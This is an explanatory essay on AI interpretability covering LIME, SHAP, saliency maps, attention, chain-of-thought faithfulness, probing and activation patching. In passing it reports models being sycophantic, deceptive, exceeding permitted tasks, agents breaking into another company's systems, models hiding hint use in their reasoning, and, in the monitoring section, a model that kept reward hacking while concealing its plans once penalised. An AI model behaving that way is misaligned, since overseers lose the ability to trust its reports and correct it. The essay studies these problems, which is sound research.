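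In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened another signal that limited flattery. This explanation of what went wrong in training is plausible, but it doesn't identify what changed inside the model. OpenAI could fix the problem without knowing that because it could restore the previous version.

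Retraining a faulty model is riskier when its developers don't know what caused the fault. Suppose a model flatters people because part of its computation estimates what the user wants to hear and pushes the answer in that direction. Its developers train it on examples of polite disagreement until it passes a sycophancy test. The training may have removed the cause, or it may have left the cause in place and added an exception for prompts like those in the test, such as a user showing off a bad poem. Both versions would pass, but the second might still agree with a user who wants to stop taking a medicine. Testing more prompts would catch more of these exceptions, but Ashby's point about sealed boxes still applies, because different networks can produce the same record of inputs and outputs.

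The pneumonia project had the same difficulty. Retraining a network without the asthma patients would have removed the known fault. But that fault arose because the data recorded outcomes after treatment, which would still have distorted the predictions for patients with chest pain.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do. These tests of behaviour kept a faulty model from the public, but OpenAI could not learn from them what to change. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If a retrained model deceives less often in the same tests, its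 developers still need other evidence to conclude that the cause is gone.

### Risks that nobody can show or rule out

Deception is especially hard to test for, because a model that deceives people only when they are unlikely to notice would behave well in most tests. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares testing for it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may reveal something, but nobody should rely on it. He argues that because models are opaque, developers can't rule out that training has produced one that deceives people or seeks power. They also can't "catch the models red-handed", so those who think the danger is real struggle to persuade anyone else. He wrote that this left mostly theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and that he could sympathise with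 both.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. There is now evidence of serious misbehaviour outside artificial experiments, though investigators still had to infer the motive. Models have also become better at recognising tests, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

Amodei's argument is a good reason to be uncertain, but someone could accept every step of it and still think deception is unlikely. The argument also sets a high standard for interpretability, because a method that finds only some of a model's deceptive computations can't rule out the rest. And Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, since he says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations.

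### The comparison with people and medicines

One reply is that people depend on many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation, and researchers still don't fully understand how lithium works in bipolar disorder. Hinton made a similar point about people, who can't explain most of what they do either.

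As with medicines, good evidence doesn't have to include a mechanism. In a randomised trial, researchers give a drug to some patients and not to others, and compare what happens. This is a black-box method, but it is much better than a held-out test because it measures what happens when people use the treatment. A trial of the pneumonia networks might well have exposed the asthma fault, but only by sending asthmatic patients home. The researchers had planned a clinical trial but thought the networks too risky to include.

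Language models are also harder to test than drugs. A company may change its model every few weeks, while a drug remains the same molecule for decades. Users can ask a chatbot almost anything, but patients in a trial are usually similar to many of those who later take the drug. A model may also act differently because it is being tested, which a pill does not. Even for drugs, a gap in testing can be disastrous. Thalidomide seemed safe as a sedative for adults but caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it.

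Comparing models with people is most convincing when the question is what the law should require. Nobody expects a bank manager who refuses a loan to describe the activity of their neurons, so it would be odd to require every lender that uses a model to describe the model's internal computation. A manager's stated reasons may be wrong, and a model's written reasoning can also misreport what produced its answer. But people have long experience of each other's mistakes, and can question a doctor whose judgement seems strange. Different doctors also make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a model has the same faults. People accept that doctors are opaque partly because they have no alternative, since nobody can record every signal in a doctor's brain. That reason doesn't apply to models, because a developer can record every activation.

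## Explaining answers from the outside

Besides counting a model's mistakes, a researcher can change parts of an input and run the model again to see which parts the answer depended on. This is one kind of post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an answer after the model gives it, usually without describing the network's computation. If such explanations were reliable, they would greatly strengthen the case that studying behaviour is enough, because people could learn the reasons for an answer without looking inside the model.

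### Removing parts of an input

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is one of the best-known methods of this kind. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it as a method for any classifier, meaning any program that sorts inputs into categories.

Suppose a classifier rates a film review as negative, and someone wants to know which words were responsible. LIME makes thousands of copies of the review, removes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a simple model that predicts the rating by adding up one number for each word still present, and it gives more weight to copies that are close to the original. If "dull" gets a large negative number, the rating tended to be lower in copies that kept "dull". In symbols, the explanation is

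$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g} \Bigl[\, C(g) + \sum_{k} w_k \,\bigl(g(k) - f(k)\bigr)^2 \Bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is a candidate simple model, and $\hat{g}$ is the candidate with the lowest total penalty. Each $k$ is an altered copy of the review, and its weight $w_k$ shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. The sum is the penalty for differences between the outputs of $g$ and $f$, and $C(g)$ is the penalty for complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues just limited the number of words $g$ could use. For pictures, LIME greys out patches instead of removing words.

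"Why Should I Trust You?" first tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to read, which used at most ten words for any one review. LIME found more than 90% of the words these classifiers used.

In the best-known LIME experiment, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the classifier labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

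| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped a lot, although there was no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without them. The fault was also easy to show as a patch of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that greying out patches could not explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture.

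They also found a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. On web pages about the two subjects, it was right only 57.3% of the time. A second classifier, trained after many of these words were removed, did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). People without expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier from the explanations. The explanations were enough to raise suspicion, while the researchers who studied chest X-rays had needed images from a third hospital system to expose a similar fault.

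### Dividing the credit among inputs

LIME's results depend on somewhat arbitrary choices, such as how quickly a copy's weight falls as the copy becomes less like the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) instead proposed using Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had devised to divide a payment fairly among people who earned it together.

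Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a review is positive. It gives 0.5 for an empty review, 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". Together, the two words lower the probability by 0.4, but each word's share of that change depends on which one we add first.

| | Effect of "not" | Effect of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "not" first | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Adding "good" first | −0.8 | +0.4 |
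| Average (Shapley value) | −0.45 | +0.05 |

For an input $i$ out of $n$ inputs, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ runs over every set of the other inputs, including the empty set, and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in it. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two words, both fractions are one half.

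The values always add up to the total change, here −0.4. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other way of giving each input a single number has this property and meets two further conditions. One is that an input's number must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more in every combination.

But a fair division of credit can hide how the model behaves. A second classifier could start at 0.5, subtract 0.45 for "not" and add 0.05 for "good", regardless of the other word. Its Shapley values for "not good" would be the same as the first classifier's, even though "not" reverses the effect of "good" in the first classifier and the words don't affect each other in the second. Given "good" alone, the first classifier returns 0.9 and the second 0.55, but the Shapley values don't show this difference.

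Twenty words have over a million combinations, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample. An input such as a loan applicant's age can't be deleted, so Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, averages the model's output over the values that the missing input might have. To simplify this, programs often treat the inputs as independent, which means they may test the model on impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years.

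### Highlighting pixels with gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, highlighted the pixels that mattered most in a picture. If a network's score for "dog" were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show how much each pixel mattered. The score of a real network is much more complicated, but near a particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

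$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

$S_c(I)$ is the score that image $I$ gets for category $c$, and $b$ is a constant. Each entry of $w$ is a gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. A saliency map shows the size of these gradients as brightness. A program can compute them all by working backwards through the network once, much as it does in training.

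Computing a gradient map requires the weights, so it is a white-box method, but the map describes only how the output depends on the input. Two networks that gave the same score to every possible image would have identical gradient maps, even if their internal computations were very different. Barez and colleagues say more generally that input attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, indicate which inputs matter but not necessarily how the model uses them.

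Gradients can also miss an input that matters. Suppose a score rises with the number of stripes in a picture but stops rising at three. In a picture with ten stripes, a slight change to any of them leaves the score the same, so the gradients are zero even though the stripes are the only reason for the score.

Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner of the contest they entered. Unlike the winner's network, though, theirs had learned only from category labels. The maps clearly contained information about where the objects were. But a map that outlines a dog may look right to us because we would look at the dog, even if the network's answer didn't depend on it.

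### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that researchers often confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may trust the prediction for reasons that played no part in producing it.

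Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would have to know already how the model reached its answer, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Even an explanation that helps people may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, but none of the highlights would show what the model had relied on.

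A test of faithfulness therefore needs another standard. Ribeiro and colleagues used readable classifiers, so they knew which words the classifiers relied on. For larger models, researchers often delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the answer changes. Others have assumed that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way, and that a good method should therefore explain them alike, but the two staircase lamps behave alike and work differently.

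In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests that do not depend on what people find convincing. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the saliency maps at each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while working backwards, produced nearly the same maps throughout, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM.

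Maps from two other methods still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, but they no longer agreed with the original maps about which pixels counted for or against the answer. Someone looking only at the brightness of the pixels could easily have missed this.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise it. The maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

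A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the results depend on the images and the task. Each picture in its experiments contained multiple objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave a visibly different map for a random network. This makes the original result less damning, since the outlines and the relevant object are often in the same place in ordinary photographs. But it doesn't help anyone tell whether a single convincing map of an ordinary photograph reflects the network or just the outlines.

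Doubts of this kind were growing when the researcher Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he meant the term to distinguish the study of a network's circuits from saliency methods.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers in natural language processing often used attention to explain a model's answers. Before transformers became standard, many language models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a list of numbers at each word. An attention layer gave each list a weight and computed the weighted average, much as an attention head does in a transformer. People coloured the words by weight and took the brightest ones to be the reasons for the answer.

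Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against treating attention as an explanation of a network's answer. One of their networks gave a film review containing the words "what a waste of time" a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative, and gave the largest share of its attention to "waste". They then searched for different shares while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Moving the attention to "was" also gave 0.01, and shuffling the shares at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the answer, so highlighting either one is misleading.

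They also found that attention agreed only weakly with other measures of importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 in a recurrent network and about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. A likely reason for the difference is that the recurrent network's list of numbers at "was" also contains information about other words, so attention to that position is not attention to that word alone.

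Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that nobody can set attention independently of the rest of the network, because training adjusts them together. Jain and Wallace had changed the shares separately for each review, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce the altered shares. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought attention only needed to provide one explanation among several, so the shares that the network used could still be informative even if others would have led to the same answer.

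They first checked whether attention was needed at all. On two sets of news articles, giving every word an equal share worked almost as well, so they set those datasets aside. On four others, they trained complete networks that imitated the original predictions while using different attention, which supports Jain and Wallace. They then gave each set of shares to a simpler model that looked at every word separately, to see whether the shares pointed to useful words. The scores below combine the fraction of positive cases the model found with the fraction of its positive answers that were right, and 1 is perfect.

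| Shares given to the simpler model | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention was useful in every case, and the alternative was much worse in three out of four. So attention had picked out words that were informative about the task, but this doesn't establish that those words produced a particular answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that their results should worry anyone who looks to attention for the one true explanation. The problem may be less general than it first seemed. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that their method failed to produce different attention on question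 answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Models that explain themselves

A language model can also produce its own explanation in words. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a LIME explanation, this reasoning can contribute to the answer, because the model computes the answer partly from the text it has just written. However, the reasoning may not include everything that affected the answer.

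In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what led to their answers, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long out of date. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models argued for the wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern.

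Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two such models by planting a hint such as "the answer is C" in the prompt. In such tests, researchers ask each question with and without the hint, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint in the cases where it switched to the hinted answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases where a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in the question but used one anyway.

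Sometimes a reader can tell from the text alone that a model's written reasoning leaves something out. A model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 in a later step without mentioning the correction. It must have obtained the 13 by some computation that the written reasoning doesn't describe.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be accurate, because no short text can describe everything a network computes. On three small open models, they found, like others, that at least 80% of explanations failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. But when they replaced those explanations with three dots, the answer changed again in more than 20% of cases in many settings and 60% in one. In those cases, the model had used the written reasoning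 even though that reasoning left out the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many explanations for each question. When the hint came from "a Stanford professor", one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as evidence that individual explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a user normally reads one explanation, and a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would still have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. For hints hidden in formatting code or marked with black squares, more attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

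It may matter little to someone relying on an explanation whether an omission makes it unfaithful or incomplete. If the decisive factor were missing, a lender that must give its principal reasons for refusing a loan would give the wrong ones in either case. Researchers also have no agreed test for telling the two apart. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open problem because researchers measure it with different proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

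Many researchers nevertheless treat written reasoning as an account of what the model computed. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on the subject from 2024 and 2025, and they estimated that 217 depended on this assumption, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Using written reasoning as a warning

Written reasoning can still help catch bad behaviour even when it is incomplete, as long as a model planning something harmful often writes the plan down. A model is more likely to do this on a long, difficult task, where it may need to write down intermediate steps, than in a hint experiment, where copying the planted answer takes almost no reasoning.

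In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported using a second model to monitor the written reasoning of a model in training. The monitor detected plans to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It detected more of the cheating this way than by checking only the model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing such plans, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning them. Written reasoning is therefore a more reliable warning if developers don't train the model to make that reasoning look good.

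Reading a model's written reasoning also takes few resources, so a company can do it for every task its model performs. Outsiders can use LIME on a closed model or plant hints in its prompts through the ordinary interface, as long as the owner allows enough prompts, although many companies show users only a summary of the reasoning. These methods may be enough for many practical purposes, such as finding out that a classifier relies on message headers.

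Methods that explain answers from the outside are weakest when nobody knows which influence to look for. When researchers plant a hint themselves, they can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions using it. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but checking it by other means before treating it as an explanation. Some of what it leaves out may be visible inside the model. In 2026, Anthropic reported finding a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts that don't appear in its output.

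## Finding information inside a model and showing that the model uses it

Researchers found numbers they could interpret inside language models before transformers became standard. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. Each network stores a list of numbers, called memory cells, that it updates at every character. The researchers coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time.

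One cell's activation started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character, so it worked as a line-length counter. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or rose as code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell tracked a quotation of about 230 characters, although training traced errors back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the network learned from shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones. They did not change these cells to test whether the network's predictions depended on them.

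Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) made such a change in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. They then trained a simple classifier on its activations and noticed that one unit tracked sentiment. That unit alone separated positive from negative film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

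Fixing the unit at +1 while the network was writing produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1 the network wrote complaints, though some contained a positive sentence. The paper prints samples without counting how often this worked, but the samples are evidence that the unit affected what the network wrote.

### Reading a property with a probe

The classifier in the sentiment experiment was a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a given property from a model's activations. The model's own weights stay fixed while the probe trains. The most common kind is linear:

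$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one word in one layer, and $A$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and biases. The probe computes one score for each possible label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in the last step of a language model.

Suppose a layer has only two entries, and that at the word "run" they are (3, 1) in "a long run" and (1, 2) in "they run". A trained probe might score "noun" by subtracting the second entry from the first, and "verb" by subtracting the first from the second. In "a long run" the scores are 2 and −2, so the probability of a noun is 0.98. In "they run" the scores are −1 and 1, so the probability of a verb is 0.88. If the probe does this well on thousands of new sentences, the layer contains information about parts of speech.

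A successful probe is not enough to show that the model has worked out the parts of speech and relies on them. The probe is also trained, so it may have learned the task itself instead of reading something the model has computed. Even if the model has computed the information, later layers may ignore it.

### Probes that memorise

A probe could label most parts of speech correctly even if the model didn't represent grammar. If the activations merely identify each word, the probe can memorise that "table" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. They randomly assigned each word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "run" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise them.

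Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden neurons, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden neurons, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
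| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Replacing the linear probe with one that has 1,000 hidden neurons raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the larger probe's slightly better score on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo. Accuracy alone also gives an incomplete comparison between layers, since layer 1 has higher accuracy but layer 2 has higher selectivity, perhaps because a word's identity is easier to recover from layer 1.

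*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task differs too much from grammar. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the random task it always has the same tag, so memorising each word's tag is the best possible strategy. A probe that can memorise random tags hasn't necessarily memorised the real ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that needs no random task. The measure is roughly the number of bits needed to send the correct tags to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. If the activations already separate nouns from verbs, a simple probe makes few errors and the message is short.

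Another check is to run the same probe on an untrained model. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many early probing methods, without proper experimental design, appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

### Removing the information

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Elman's 1991 analysis of plural subjects left the same question open. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and measuring how much worse the model performed.

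If a probe reads a property along a direction $w$, one can remove that direction from an activation $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the "run" example, the noun direction is (1, −1). Removing it turns (3, 1) into (2, 2) and (1, 2) into (1.5, 1.5). The two entries of each vector are now equal, so the probe gives "noun" and "verb" a probability of 0.5 each in both sentences. In a real model, a new probe can often find the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training new probes and removing what each one found, until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

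They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. Removing hundreds of directions would damage any model, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT's accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
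|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Detailed part-of-speech information took up 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which explains why removing random directions also did so much harm, though removing the part-of-speech directions did far more. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tags separately and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, so the model had probably lost mostly part-of-speech information.

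The starts of phrases are the clearest case of information that is present but hardly used. The probe found them with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information did no harm. The information may have helped slightly when BERT had to predict a hidden word, which is closer to how it was trained. Accuracy on that task fell from 57.7% to 56.9% after the information was removed, compared with 57.5% after random removal.

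These experiments apply only to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last. Barez and colleagues add that a model may perform equally well after information is removed because it has another copy or another way to reach the answer. Removal can also damage other information that shares the same directions.

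### Copying an activation from one prompt to another

Amnesic probing is one kind of intervention. Activation patching is more targeted, because it replaces an activation with one from a similar prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

1. Run the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations. The model should answer "Paris".
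2. Run the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the scores for the possible answers. The model should prefer "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one, such as the output of one MLP layer at the last word of the landmark's name.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the later layers used it. To measure how far it moved, let $D$ be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome":

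$$\text{share restored} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" score 14 and 9 in the clean run, 8 and 13 in the corrupted run, and 12 and 10 in the patched run. Subtracting the "Rome" score from the "Paris" score gives 5, −5 and 2, so the patch reverses (2 + 5) / (5 + 5), or 70%, of the change caused by the corruption. A researcher repeats the patched run for each layer and position to find where patches have the largest effect.

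The result of patching depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" into the English prompt would locate information about the language instead of the landmark. Patching between prompts ending in "the city of" and "the country of" would locate the part that determines which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves. Setting an activation to zero can't distinguish these kinds of information, because it removes all of them at once.

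Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If an answer needs both parts A and B, restoring A alone won't help, but corrupting A will break the answer. If either part is enough, restoring A will work, but corrupting A won't change the answer because B is still intact.

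Real models contain backups of this kind. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that take over a task when researchers disable the heads that normally perform it. In one study, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. A researcher who disabled only the original head would therefore see about 30% of its normal effect and could badly underestimate its importance.

### Where does a model store a fact?

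Patching seems well suited to finding where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Kevin Meng and colleagues tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), using a method they called causal tracing. They added random noise to the numbers representing the subject, "The Space Needle", and then restored activations from the clean run one place at a time. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from one model in which the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject can recover much of the lost probability.

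On average, the largest effects from the MLPs came from early to middle layers at that token. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers there store facts, and they built an editing method called ROME on this idea. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different kind of language model, explains how it works. A table of weights turns each list of inputs into a list of outputs, so one can treat it as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k$ is the list of neuron activations that the subject produces. To make the model answer "England" instead of "France", ROME searches for a value $v$ that leads to "England", then adds a small correction $\Delta$ to the weights $W$ so that

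$$(W + \Delta)\,k \approx v$$

The correction is a simple, rank-one matrix and should leave other facts unchanged. Ordinary retraining was much worse at preserving those facts. After retraining, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, always gave the new answer but answered nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects incorrectly. Meng and colleagues found that edits also worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, and took this as confirmation that they knew where and how the model stores facts.

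But the agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked 652 individual facts that GPT-J knew. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, an edit to a given layer should work better for facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

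Edits at nearly every layer Hase and colleagues tried achieved over 96% of the greatest possible increase in the new answer's probability, so there was little variation to explain, which makes the missing correlation less striking. But ROME also works well at layer 6 even though tracing places many facts in layers 16 to 20, which is hard to explain if each fact has one location and an edit must reach it. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts with several editing methods, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

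An edit to one layer may override information that other layers contribute, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. A successful edit therefore isn't good evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact.

The tracing result also depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. The clear peak that noise had produced around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise creates activations unlike those that normally occur in the model and disrupts its usual computation, but they don't claim that the original peak was an illusion.

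A claim that a fact "is stored in layer 16" needs a description of the experiment behind it. Tracing finds activations that can restore an answer after a particular kind of damage, while editing finds weights that can be changed to produce a new answer. Neither shows that the model keeps the fact in only one place, and Barez and colleagues note that transformers often hold the same information in several places. Tracing was still useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

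### What probes can establish

Later experiments have found that probing and patching can disagree in both directions. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), probes could read the number of objects in a picture from certain activations in the last layer of a vision transformer, but patching those activations did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching could change the answer even though probes recovered little about the number. A part of a model may therefore matter even when a probe fails on it, because it may carry an intermediate result that the probe wasn't trained to detect.

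A probe can also correctly detect information in a model without showing where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, a probe along one direction was informative throughout the first 16 layers, but changing activations along that direction had its largest effect in one of those layers.

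In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They then split the probe's direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of simpler components called features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, though chance would give fewer than one.

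Removing 16 of the shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed it on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. The comparison favored the shared features, because the researchers had selected them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. Even so, the experiment shows that the features that matter most to a probe may have little effect on the model.

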